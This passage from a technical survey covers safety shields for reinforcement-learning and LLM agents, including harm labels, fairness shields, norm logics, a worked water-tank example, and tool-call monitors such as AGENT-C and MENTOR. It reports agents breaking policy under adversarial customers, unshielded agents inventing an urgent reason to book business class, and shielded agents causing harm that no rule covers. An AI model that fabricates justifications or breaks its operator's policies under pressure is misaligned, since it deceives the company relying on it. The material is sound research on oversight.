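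Richens and colleagues prove that the expected gain in U over the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so an agent that maximizes expected survival is indifferent between them. They suggest subtracting an additional penalty for harm, which makes treatment 1 the better choice.

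A trace that records only the treatment and the outcome doesn't contain enough information to calculate the harm, and neither do outcome statistics. If 50 percent of patients survive untreated and 80 percent survive with treatment, the share who die with treatment but would have lived without it could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. The calculation requires a structural causal model, which specifies how each outcome follows from its causes and from chance.

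A designer who has such a model can use it to define an extra proposition, "harmful", that is true when an action's expected harm exceeds some threshold. G ¬harmful is then an ordinary invariant that a shield can enforce, and the labelling function makes the comparison with other possible runs. The "harmful" label is harder to check than a "collision" label, which a person can compare with a camera image, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment.

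The designer also has to choose the default action. If the default is treatment 1 instead of no treatment, leaving a patient untreated has an expected harm of 0.3, because 30 percent of patients die untreated but would have survived with treatment 1. A shield that uses this default could block inaction. The right default depends on the question. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, and judging negligence against standard clinical practice.

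### Equal treatment of groups

Fairness between groups of people, which is unrelated to temporal fairness, also involves a comparison. A common criterion, demographic parity, requires a decision-maker to accept members of two groups at about the same rate. A single rejected application is not evidence of bias, even if the applicant belongs to a disadvantaged group.

The requirement becomes a property of one trace if the trace contains many decisions and has a fixed length. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, use this to protect against biased classifiers. For two groups a and b, they require that after T decisions

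|accepted_a / applicants_a − accepted_b / applicants_b| ≤ κ,

where κ is the largest permitted difference. If a group has no applicants, they count the bias as zero. A sequence of T decisions that exceeds κ is a bad prefix, so this is a safety property. The shield needs only four counters instead of the whole history.

For example, let T be 4 and κ be 0.5. The first two applicants belong to group a, and the classifier accepts both. The third belongs to group b, and the classifier recommends rejection. If the shield allows the rejection and the last applicant belongs to group a, the final acceptance rate will be 3/3 or 2/3 for group a and 0/1 for group b. Either way, the difference exceeds 0.5. The shield therefore has to accept the third applicant, one step before the period ends. The same backward reasoning made a shield steer a drone away from a wall several moves in advance.

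Cano and colleagues also assign a cost to each changed decision. Their algorithm starts from the end of the period, where a sequence of decisions has cost zero if it is fair and infinite cost if it is not. At each earlier point, for each possible applicant and recommendation, it either keeps the recommendation or changes it and adds the cost of the change, whichever gives the lower total. It then averages these totals, weighted by the probability of each input. With p counters, the computation takes time proportional to Tᵖ times the number of possible inputs, whereas keeping whole histories would take exponential time.

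The shield minimizes expected cost, so it may make a low-cost change to a borderline decision early to avoid a likely, higher-cost change later. It therefore doesn't interfere minimally in the sense used for safety shields. Incorrect probability estimates can make the cost higher than necessary, but every run is still guaranteed to be fair at the end.

The guarantee covers the acceptance rates in one series of decisions, not whether the classifier is biased. A classifier that accepts everyone with probability 0.5 is unbiased, but in a short series the gap between the groups' acceptance rates can exceed κ by chance, and the shield will then overrule the classifier. Accepting everyone or rejecting everyone always satisfies demographic parity. The criterion also doesn't answer the counterfactual question of whether a particular applicant would have been accepted as a member of the other group.

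Cano and colleagues also consider equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among qualified people. To apply it, the shield needs information after each decision about whether the person was qualified. A lender may never find this out about people it turned away.

Extending the guarantee beyond a single period is harder. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a simple approach that resets the counters to zero after every T decisions. Each period is then fair by itself, but the periods combined may not be. Suppose a company accepts 80 percent of applicants from both groups in one period and 20 percent in the next. If group a has 90 applicants in the first period and 10 in the second, while group b has 10 and then 90, the company accepts 74 of 100 applicants from group a overall and 26 of 100 from group b.

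Cano and colleagues therefore define periodic fairness by counting from the beginning and checking the total after every T decisions. Their three methods guarantee fairness only under assumptions about how many members of each group appear in a period. In their experiments, the shielded classifiers were fair in every run with a fixed horizon and in most runs with repeated checks. *Towards Responsible AI* conjectures that an optimal shield for the periodic case has no finite description. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) provides a short-term guarantee that holds only with high probability, and adds a guarantee about long-run fairness.

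### Duties that apply after a violation

Suppose a robot must not enter a restricted area, but if it does enter, it must leave at the next step. The obvious translation is

G ¬enter ∧ G(enter → X leave).

The second half of the formula adds nothing. If the robot never enters, the second half is automatically true. If it enters once, the first half is false for the whole trace, so the formula is false whether the robot leaves at once or stays for an hour. The shield's safety automaton is in its error state either way, and every later action counts as equally bad.

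Philosophers call such second rules contrary-to-duty obligations. Their standard example is "gentle murder", which consists of the rules "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently". Legal codes contain many of these obligations, such as the duty to pay compensation after breaking a rule.

Governatori argues that this is a fundamental problem for temporal logic. An obligation stays in force when someone violates it, so a violation is not an inconsistency, whereas a trace that violates G ¬enter makes the formula false. Alechina (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replies that his argument refutes only one translation, which reads "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true". She shows that ordinary LTL can describe exactly which runs comply with the norms in his example.

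*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) proves that no LTL operator can stand for "it is obligatory that". The negation of an obligation is a permission, and nobody can violate a permission, so a run that complies with an obligation also complies with its negation. If an LTL formula were true on exactly the runs that comply with the obligation, and its negation on exactly those that comply with the permission, such a run would have to satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible. LTL can still describe the runs that comply with a single obligation. For "p is obligatory when q holds", the formula is G(q → p).

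This description fails for a contrary-to-duty obligation in one of two ways. Neufeld and colleagues prove that if the designer requires full compliance, removing the second duty changes nothing. If the designer also accepts runs that violate the first duty but fulfil the second, removing the first duty usually changes nothing. The murder rules then permit gentle killing.

They demonstrate this in a game where a merchant carries goods through a forest with bandits. The merchant must avoid two dangerous areas, but if it is in danger, it must negotiate by handing over its goods. Requiring full compliance amounts to G ¬danger, under which the merchant cannot leave its home area because the trip would force it into danger. Without the duty to avoid danger, the most profitable path leads through both dangerous areas. Neither formula produces the intended behaviour, which is to avoid danger where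 possible and to negotiate where it is not.

An extra variable can help here. If "forced" is true when every route leads through danger, the designer can write

G(danger → forced) ∧ G(danger → negotiate).

The second rule now has an effect, because the merchant can enter a dangerous area without violating the first. However, the designer has to foresee every situation in which a violation might be unavoidable, and the formula treats such a violation as permitted. The formula still doesn't guide a merchant that enters a dangerous area unnecessarily, because the first rule is then permanently false.

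### Exceptions and priorities

Exceptions are easier to express in LTL, because the designer can build them into the condition of a rule. "No entry, except in an emergency" becomes G(enter → emergency). But the designer can't add an exception in LTL without changing the original formula. If a later rule forbids entry during a gas leak, even in an emergency, the designer has to rewrite the formula as G(enter → (emergency ∧ ¬gas)).

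Defeasible deontic logic is designed for such revisions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) explains that the logic's strict rules always hold, while its defeasible rules hold unless there is evidence to the contrary. A third kind of rule, a defeater, can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. The logic also includes a ranking that settles conflicts between rules, so a designer can add an exception as a separate rule.

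Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni translate such rules into LTL automatically. For every combination of propositions, their algorithm uses a theorem prover to check whether the agent is failing to fulfill an obligation that applies. The resulting formula forbids every combination where it is. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of propositions, but the algorithm has to run only once, before training.

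They tested it on a merchant that had to avoid deforestation but was allowed to pick up wood if it had none. The formula produced the right behaviour. A more complex version also counted cutting down a tree as deforestation. The labels described states, not actions, so the formula represented cutting as a step from "at a tree" to "at wood". On a different map, the merchant could make the same step by walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell with wood on the ground, and the formula would forbid that too. Adding the merchant's action as a proposition would remove this ambiguity.

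A "normative supervisor" can apply the theorem prover at every step and filter the agent's actions, instead of translating the rules. If no action complies, it selects a lesser evil. In the game with the bandits, the supervisor produced the intended behaviour, which neither LTL formula could. But it checks only for immediate violations, so it cannot steer the agent away from situations where every action will break a rule. It also slows the agent down. The comparison is limited because Neufeld and colleagues chose the best paths under the LTL formulas by hand instead of running an actual shield.

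Another response is to penalize each violation instead of strictly dividing traces into allowed and forbidden. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) does this with formulas that describe violations. An agent complies with most rules even while doing nothing, so the simpler method of rewarding compliance could lead it to prolong its run to collect more rewards.

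Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, extend the method to large neural networks. Each rule has its own automaton, which the method resets after a violation. Later violations therefore also count, and an agent that has broken one rule still has a reason to follow the others. The sizes of the penalties express the priorities.

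They tested it in the video game *Pac-Man*, where the player can eat ghosts for extra points. Agents that were not trained on any norms ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. A penalty for eating ghosts reduced this to less than 0.01, but it also cut one agent's average score from 1,490 to 869. In a harder test, the agent had to eat a ghost before it reached 100 points, which conflicted with the ban, and to stand still for a turn after eating one. With the better of two learning algorithms, the agent ate 1.1 ghosts per game and missed the 100-point requirement in about 3 percent of games. It failed to stand still only about 3 times in 1,000 games, so it had learned a duty that applies only after a violation. These figures are averages over many test games played after training, and penalties, unlike a shield, cannot guarantee compliance on every run.

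Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler also argue against giving one norm absolute priority over another. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car should stay in the garage, because any trip carries some risk. They therefore weight the norms, so that a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight deterioration on a major one. In the game, further raising the weight of the more important norm improved compliance with it only marginally and made compliance with the less important norm much worse.

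## How safety specifications are written in practice

To build a shield, a designer names the hazards, chooses the propositions and a labelling function for them, writes the rules and describes the environment. The designer then computes the shield, which is the only step that runs without human judgement, and inspects what it blocks.

### A hot-water tank from start to finish

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate these steps with a tank that stores hot water. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to keep the heater's energy use low. The designer doesn't know how energy use depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn this relationship.

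The designer first lists what could go wrong. A water tank, for example, could overflow or run dry, and frequent switching could wear out its valve. A rule can forbid an overflow directly, but wear builds up gradually and no single switch ruins the valve. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore limit switching by requiring each new setting to last at least three seconds. They leave high energy use off the list because the reward already covers it.

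The rules need propositions only for the valve's setting and for whether the level is above 0 and below 100 litres. With one step per second, the specification is

```
G(level > 0)
∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))
∧ G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

The first two conjuncts forbid running dry and overflowing. The third requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps, three in all. The fourth requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for the same time.

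The environment model has to describe how fast the level can change. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, whatever the agent does. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and nothing flows in while it is closed. In one second, the level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre if it is closed. The model leaves out the heater and the temperature because they don't appear in any rule.

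The computation then combines the rules with the model to produce a game. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all rule violations into one state and all departures from the model into another, which leaves 602 states. This total matches the two merged states plus 600 others, one for each combination of 100 levels, two valve settings (open or closed), and three durations of the current setting (one, two, or at least three seconds).

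If the level is measured in whole litres, the shield can let the agent open the valve at 93 litres but not at 94. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, nothing flows out and the level rises by 3 × 2 = 6 litres, from 93 to the maximum of 99. The agent can then close the valve, which stops the level from rising further.

Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which the tank can lose 3 litres. At least 1 litre must remain, so the agent may close the valve at 4 litres but not at 3. If the level has dropped to 1 litre by the end of those three seconds, the agent can reopen the valve, and the level cannot fall further because the smallest inflow equals the largest outflow.

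Alshiekh and colleagues report the limits of 93 and 4. The same reasoning gives the rest of the shield:

| Valve | Level in litres | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| switched less than three seconds ago | any safe level | only keeping the setting |
| closed for three seconds or more | 1 | only opening |
| closed for three seconds or more | 2 to 93 | either setting |
| closed for three seconds or more | 94 to 99 | only staying closed |
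| open for three seconds or more | 1 to 3 | only staying open |
| open for three seconds or more | 4 to 97 | either setting |
| open for three seconds or more | 98 or 99 | only closing |

An engineer can inspect a table like this without reading any temporal logic. If it showed the shield blocking the valve from opening at 60 litres, a rule or the model would be wrong. The table also shows how much each rule restricts the agent. If every setting had to last ten seconds, the agent could open the valve only at 79 litres or below and close it only at 11 litres or above.

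Inspection can also reveal which parts of the model matter most. For example, the whole guarantee depends on a seemingly minor detail, the lower limit on the inflow. If an open valve might let in only half a litre per second, a steady outflow of 1 litre per second would empty the tank even with the valve open, so no shield would exist for any starting level.

The computation took less than a second. In simulation, agents trained with and without the shield both found the best way to run the tank, but the shielded agents found it much sooner.

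### From raw states to propositions

The tank's labels come almost directly from a gauge. Most environments need a more elaborate labelling function, and the design of that function can determine whether a rule is enforceable.

In another experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues train a simulated car to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The simulator provides the car's exact position and heading, but the shield receives only labels indicating the sides on which a wall is less than 60 pixels away. The car moves 3 pixels per step and turns by at most 7.5 degrees. A car heading straight for a wall therefore needs 12 steps to turn parallel to it and gets about 23 pixels closer while turning. A label that changes at 60 pixels leaves room for this turn, but one that changed at 15 pixels would come too late, even though the rule "never hit a wall" would be the same.

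Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, faced a harder case. They wrote 42 properties for 31 games on the Atari 2600 console. Interpreting the console's memory proved difficult even for simple properties, so their labelling functions use what a player could observe:

- *Lives.* A state is unsafe if the life counter has just gone down.
- *Score.* In *Boxing*, the function adds up the points lost and marks the state unsafe at −100, when the opponent has scored a knockout.
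- *Pixels.* In *Assault*, firing too often overheats the player's gun and costs a life. The life counter cannot distinguish this from other deaths, so the function has to examine the screen itself.

The full version of the Atari paper notes that pixel labels took by far the most work and are the most prone to mistakes. An error in one of these labels has the same effect as an error in the formula, but someone reviewing the formula would not find it because it is in the image-processing code.

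### What published shields specify

The rules in published experiments are mostly short. In the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot must not crash into walls or into a moving opponent. The smaller grid also contains bombs, and the robot must not stay on one for more than two consecutive steps. This last rule can be written as G ¬(bomb ∧ X bomb ∧ XX bomb).

They also shield an agent that plays *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine that rescues divers. One rule requires the submarine to surface before its oxygen runs out. The other forbids it to surface if it has enough oxygen and has not yet collected any divers. The construction treats both rules alike, although only the first addresses a hazard that a real submarine would face. The second encodes how to play, since surfacing without divers is a mistake only because of how the game works.

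The agent in this experiment received only screen images, while the shield took the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers from the simulator. The shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's performance. A real submarine could use the same shield only if it had instruments to measure all three quantities.

Most of the rules in these specifications are plain invariants. Alshiekh and colleagues use nine rules in their four test domains, if each of the tank's four conjuncts counts as a rule. Six can be written as invariants, and the other three, the bomb rule and the two valve rules, require memory. Giacobbe and colleagues define each Atari property as a set of unsafe states, so all of those properties are invariants.

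The Atari rules are less simple than this suggests, because their labelling functions may use the history of the game. The *Boxing* label keeps a running total of lost points, which is a form of memory. A designer can always move memory from the formula to the labels in this way. This makes the formula easier to read, but the designer must program the memory by hand instead of having an algorithm derive it from a temporal formula.

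The Atari suite also shows how loosely authors use the word "safe". In *Bowling*, one property marks any failure to score a strike as unsafe, and another marks any throw that misses all the pins. Giacobbe and colleagues call their choice of properties "highly subjective". They tested agents from several learning algorithms and found 24 properties that every agent violated and only 4 that every agent satisfied. Agents that earned more reward also tended to have more safe runs, with a correlation of 0.69. That correlation is unsurprising if many of the properties measure skill, so it is weak evidence about how reward relates to safety in a narrower sense.

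Nobody had a usable model of these games, so Giacobbe and colleagues used the emulator, the program that runs them, instead. Before each move, their shield tries possible continuations for a fixed number of steps and blocks moves that have no safe continuation of that length. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with search depth, reaching about 1.9 million for five moves with 18 possible actions, although the search usually finds a safe one early. A five-step search was enough to enforce every "shallow" property, meaning one whose violations always result from the last ten frames. It did not help prevent missed pins in *Bowling*, because the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames earlier. If no safe continuation exists, the shield allows any move. It therefore gives no guarantee beyond its search depth, unlike a shield computed from a winning region.

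### Tools and what the user has to supply

TEMPEST is a tool that computes shields for environments with known probabilities. It builds on Storm, a program that calculates how likely a probabilistic system is to satisfy a temporal formula. Its users used to write their own code to connect the resulting shield to a learning agent. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, provide a Python library, TempestPy, that makes this connection through a standard interface for reinforcement learning. The user still has to supply four things:

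- a model of the environment in PRISM, a modelling language for probabilistic systems;
- a property, such as `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]`, which asks for the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps;
- a threshold for the risk of an action, such as 0.05;
- a translation function that converts each observation into values for the model's variables.

For a post-shield, the user also chooses how to replace a blocked action, for example by braking.

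A PRISM model consists of variables and commands. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives the example `[a0] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=2)`. In state 0, action a0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to state 2 with probability 0.3. A line such as `label "empty" = s=3` defines a proposition that is true in state 3. Gross uses this language to examine a trained policy that orders blood platelets, which expire after about five days. Under that policy, the probability that stocks run out within 200 steps was 2.9 percent. This example checks a finished policy, but a designer could use the same kind of model and label to compute a shield.

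TempestPy applies its threshold to each decision separately, so the risk over a whole run can exceed it, as in the four-step task in the previous section. If no action meets the threshold, the tool allows the least risky ones. In one test, an agent crossing slippery ground next to lava still fell into the lava a few times during training under thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. In another, Pranger and Könighofer modelled a second agent as an opponent and set the threshold to zero, which amounts to a classical shield.

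They regard the model as the main remaining obstacle. Their MiniGridSafe library generates the PRISM model automatically for grid worlds, so the user needs no translation function. For other environments, someone must still decide which details matter for safety and write them in PRISM. The model also has to be small, because TEMPEST lists every state individually.

Spectra is a specification language with its own synthesis tools, and its specifications contain no probabilities. Users declare which variables the environment controls and which the system controls, then write assumptions and guarantees in the GR(1) form described earlier. The tool reports whether the specification is realizable and, if it is, computes a controller. Spectra suits designers who can say what the environment will never do, or will do again and again, but not how often. Designers who have data on frequencies and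 can accept some risk are a better fit for TEMPEST.

### Reusable patterns and traffic rules

Few engineers write temporal logic fluently. In the late 1990s, Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett collected more than 500 specifications from other people's projects and found that about nine in ten followed a small number of patterns. An engineer can choose a pattern by its description and fill in the propositions. Five of the basic ones are:

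| Pattern | Meaning | Formula | Can a standard shield enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | p never happens | G ¬p | yes |
| Universality | p always holds | G p | yes |
| Precedence | p happens only after s has happened | ¬p W s | yes |
| Existence | p happens at some point | F p | only with a deadline |
| Response | every p leads to an s | G(p → F s) | only with a deadline |

"Yes" assumes that the starting state is in the winning region. Each pattern also has a scope, such as "after q" or "between q and r". For example, "after q, p never happens" is G(q → G ¬p). Response was the most common pattern in the collection, so a standard shield can guarantee many of the requirements engineers write only if they include a deadline.

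Patterns help with the form of a rule but not its content, and much of the content of a traffic rule remains to be decided. Alshiekh and colleagues mention three traffic rules that a shield for a self-driving car might enforce: drive in the correct lane, never jump a red light and never exceed the speed limit.

The speed limit is the easiest rule to specify. It becomes the invariant G(speed ≤ limit), though the labelling function has to get the current limit from a map or road signs.

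The red-light rule is just as easy to write: G(red → ¬crossing), where "crossing" is true while the car passes the stop line. But if the model lets the light turn red at any moment, a car one metre from the line at normal speed cannot obey the rule, so the shield has to make the car approach every green light very slowly. To avoid this, the designer has to add the amber phase to the model. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops within about 19 metres. If it keeps its speed, it travels about 42 metres in three seconds of amber. A car more than 19 metres from the line when amber appears can stop, and a car less than 42 metres away can pass the line before red. The car can therefore obey the rule from any position, and the shield can allow normal speed. With one second of amber, the car would travel only 14 metres, so a car between 14 and 19 metres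 from the line could neither stop nor pass in time.

A rule that a car must drive in the correct lane needs exceptions for overtaking, parked cars and roadworks, and each exception needs its own propositions. Another driver can make the car violate a safe-distance rule by cutting in, so a workable version allows a few seconds to restore the gap. Such a rule needs exact times and distances, which designers can express more easily in signal temporal logic than in LTL.

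### Rules for language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar methods to language-model agents, which act by calling software tools, for instance to look up an order or book a flight. Here the trace is the sequence of calls and their results. A shield can check each call before it takes effect. The rules often come from a company's written policy.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AGENT-C, a system with its own small rule language whose main building blocks closely match the patterns above. *Before* expresses precedence, *After* expresses response, *Forall* restricts every call to a tool, and *Exists* requires a call at some point. Unlike propositions in plain LTL, the rules can compare the arguments of different calls. One rule for an online shop allows the agent to look up an order only if it has already found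 a customer by email and that customer owns the order. Another allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. AGENT-C queries the shop's database for the original payment method because the calls alone are not enough to check this rule.

Kamath and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from the policy documents of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Some policies require the customer's explicit consent, which appears in the conversation but not in any tool call, so the researchers gave the agent an extra tool that only records an approval. Because the agent makes this call itself, a rule can check that the agent recorded consent but not that the customer gave it.

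For each proposed call, AGENT-C uses an automated solver to check whether the trace could still continue in a way that satisfies all the rules. If not, the call would complete a bad prefix, so AGENT-C rejects it and has the model generate another. This test is weaker than solving a game, because it requires only that compliance be possible for some results of future calls. Suppose an agent must later issue any refund it promises, but can issue one only after a successful identity check. AGENT-C would allow the promise, because the check might succeed. If the check then fails, the agent can neither issue the refund nor end the session without breaking a rule. A shield computed from a game would block the promise until the check had succeeded.

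In the tests, agents with AGENT-C always followed the policies, even when a simulated customer tried to make them break the rules. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 93 percent of ordinary shop tasks but only 24 percent of adversarial ones. With AGENT-C, the same model always complied but completed only about 80 percent of the ordinary shop tasks and 44 percent of the airline tasks.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from the policy text. The results were identical to those with the handwritten rules, although the model tended to add unnecessary checks. This test covered only ordinary shop tasks, so it would not have revealed a missing rule that matters only when a customer tries to cheat.

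Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, apply the strategy templates behind STARs to agents that have to follow a procedural manual. Their example is a company's travel policy, in which x and y stand for the start and end of a trip:

- No booking before a distance check: ¬(booked_train(x, y) ∨ booked_flight(x, y)) W checked_distance(x, y).
- No flights for trips under 500 kilometres: G(distance_small(x, y) → G ¬booked_flight(x, y)).
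- The trip must eventually be booked: F(booked_train_ok(x, y) ∨ booked_flight_ok(x, y)).

The third rule is needed because an agent could satisfy the first two by checking the distance and then stopping. On infinite traces this rule is a liveness property, but here every session should end with a call named "done", so MENTOR refuses that call until the agent has booked the trip or reached a limit on the number of calls. Agents whose calls are merely blocked often repeat the same forbidden call, so MENTOR also reminds the agent of unfinished duties and suggests a next step.

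A separate solver handles rules about arguments. For example, the agent may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. Unshielded agents often invented an urgent reason. MENTOR has a second language model, the labeller, extract the urgency from the original request, so the agent cannot make the trip count as urgent just by saying it is. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model as the labelling function makes the shield's decisions more variable.

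They compare MENTOR with three other systems: AgentSpec, Progent and DynaGuard. The following table shows where these four systems and AGENT-C get their rules:

| System | Where the rules come from | What checks a call |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | people write them in a special language | a fixed program |
| Progent | a language model writes them during the task | a fixed program |
| DynaGuard | the policy stays in plain English | a language model |
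| AGENT-C | people write them, or a language model in one test | a solver |
| MENTOR | language models write them once per manual | a precomputed game and a solver, with labels from a language model |

The main measure was the probability that an agent completes a task correctly in all five runs. On a set of banking tasks, MENTOR raised this from 0 to 76 percent for Llama 3.1, a small open model. Stronger models usually gained less. On one set of shop tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23 to 26 percent, which is within the margin of error.

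MENTOR's rules come from three language models. One translates the manual into formulas, and another uses the same manual to write sample traces, each marked as compliant or not. A program compares the formulas with these marks and sends any disagreement back for revision, and a third model resolves disputes. Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and found that compliance dropped with weaker models. They point out that agreement between formulas and samples doesn't prove that the formulas are right. If the models all misinterpret an ambiguous sentence in the same way, the formulas will match the samples and the process will end with the wrong rule.

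## Harm from missing rules and wrong formulas

A shield enforces whatever rules its designers supply, so an agent can obey every rule and still do harm. This can happen when no rule covers a hazard, when a formula doesn't mean what its author intended, or when a rule is so strict that it blocks the harmless way out of a situation.

### A hazard that no rule covers

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a robot carries parts across a workshop and earns more reward for arriving sooner. It can take three routes:

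| Route | Reward | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| through a thin partition wall | 12 | breaks the wall, which the formula forbids |
| across a floor with cables on it | 10 | crushes the cables, which the formula does not mention |
| around by the corridor | 8 | none |

The shield's only rule is G ¬wall_contact. Without the shield, an agent that maximises reward drives through the wall and leaves the cables intact. With it, the agent takes the highest-reward route that avoids the wall, and crushes the cables. Every shielded trace satisfies the formula, so the violation log stays empty. The designer never compared the two harms, and the shield reduces total harm only if a broken wall is worse than broken cables.

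A shield removes options without changing the value of those that remain, so the agent doesn't switch to the corridor. An unshielded agent maximizes expected return over all policies, while a shielded agent maximizes it over the policies the shield permits. If two policies never propose a blocked action, the difference in their expected returns is the same with or without the shield. Crossing the cables therefore still earns 2 more than using the corridor. Penalizing the agent for proposing blocked actions doesn't help either, because neither remaining route triggers the penalty.

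The designer could subtract more than 2 from the reward when the agent damages cables, or add the rule G ¬cable_contact. Both fixes require someone to think of the cables first. The new rule also needs a model that includes the cables, which the designer may have left out to keep the model small.

Researchers separate safety from reward on purpose. The survey by Könighofer and colleagues describes the specification as independent of the agent's learning objective. *FAITH* (2026) trains a task policy alongside a safety filter, the usual name in robotics for a component that corrects unsafe actions. It adds no safety term to the task reward, so policy updates don't have to reconcile two competing aims. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a filter, without regard to safety, can in the long run perform as well as one trained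 with the constraints in mind.

By this theorem, the designer loses no achievable performance by handling safety separately if the formula covers every hazard. But the theorem also implies that when the formula omits a hazard, successful training leads to the permitted behaviour with the highest reward, whatever harm that involves, which in the workshop is the route across the cables.

### Training under a shield and then removing it

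An agent might still learn some caution from its shield and apply it to other hazards. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested part of this idea in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* by checking whether agents trained under a shield stay safe without it. Their agents played a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, in which a snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. At each crossing, the shield blocks corridors with too high a risk of a collision soon.

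They compared ordinary training with three kinds of shielded training. One shield only blocked actions. Two "informed" shields also gave the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action. The strict informed shield blocked actions with a collision risk above 1 percent, and the permissive one blocked those with a risk above 50 percent. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one. These are the results for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent:

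| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 870 | 913 |
| shield | 698 | 906 |
| strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| permissive informed shield | 741 | 925 |

All the agents did about equally well with a shield. Without one, the agents trained with a shield lost more games and committed more safety violations than the agent trained without one. That agent had learned about collisions by losing games, with a penalty of −100 for each loss. A shield that only blocks actions prevents agents from learning this way.

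The informed shields added the missing penalties but did not close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that these penalties are harder to learn from, because the agent is penalized for a move that could later lead to a collision rather than for the collision itself. But in a second experiment, with an agent rewarded mainly for eating apples, the strict informed shield led to clearly fewer violations than the other shields.

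Later work mostly agrees that agents come to depend on their shields. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. The highest possible return was 250. With a filter and a weak penalty for corrections, the drone averaged 213, but only 11 once they removed the filter. When the penalty was 100 times as strong, the drone averaged 211 with or without the filter. However, every version of the drone violated the limits without the filter, including those that had trained without one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the filter on.

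*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise considers it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to cooperate with it. Training without a shield is an unreliable alternative. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), unshielded agents still reached unsafe states after training in all but one environment. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent was generally less safe than shielded ones during training, despite a strong penalty.

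*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports partly conflicting results from six grid tasks in which the agent observes only part of the state. Agents that lost their shield suddenly after 1,000 episodes averaged 502 violations after learning, compared with 1,023 for agents that never had one. Agents whose shield faded out gradually averaged 5. The agents in both shielded groups kept learning after the shield was gone, so they could still discover which actions it had been blocking, whereas the *Snake* agents had no further training before their tests without a shield. Rewards in the grid tasks were also so rare that unshielded agents often learned little.

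*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) allows designers to discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy. It also describes keeping the shield as a monitor, which it presents as particularly useful when the policy has no safety guarantees. Most learned policies have none, and a policy that is optimal for the reward may be unsafe.

All these experiments concern hazards that the shield guarded against, so they are only indirect evidence about hazards outside the formula. An agent does encounter unguarded hazards in training, and can learn to avoid them if the reward penalizes them. The workshop robot's reward has no penalty for damaging cables, so it doesn't learn to protect them with or without a shield. The experiments also give some reason to doubt that avoiding walls under a shield will teach the robot to be careful around other objects, since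 the *Snake* agents did not reliably learn to avoid even the hazard their shield guarded against. The absence of violations under a shield is therefore weak evidence that the agent's own policy is safe.

Shielded training can also encourage risky strategies. When cutting off the opponent brought a high reward, the shielded *Snake* agents concentrated on doing so instead of eating apples at a safe distance. The shield made this tactic much less dangerous by preventing collisions. An agent that learns to operate close to a hazard the shield covers could also end up closer to one it doesn't cover.

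### One rule and two wrong versions

Even if the designer has thought of a hazard, the formula may not express the intended rule. Suppose that after an alarm, a pump must stay off until an operator presses reset. If nobody presses it, the pump must stay off forever. The correct formula is

G(alarm → (¬pump W reset)).

Two plausible mistakes are to write U instead of W and to leave out the G. Two traces are enough to tell all three versions apart:

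- **Trace 1:** The alarm sounds at the first step. The pump stays off, and nobody ever presses reset.
- **Trace 2:** Nothing happens at the first step. The alarm sounds at the second, the pump runs at the third, and the operator presses reset at the fourth.

| Formula | Trace 1 | Trace 2 |
|---|---|---|
| G(alarm → (¬pump W reset)) | satisfied | violated |
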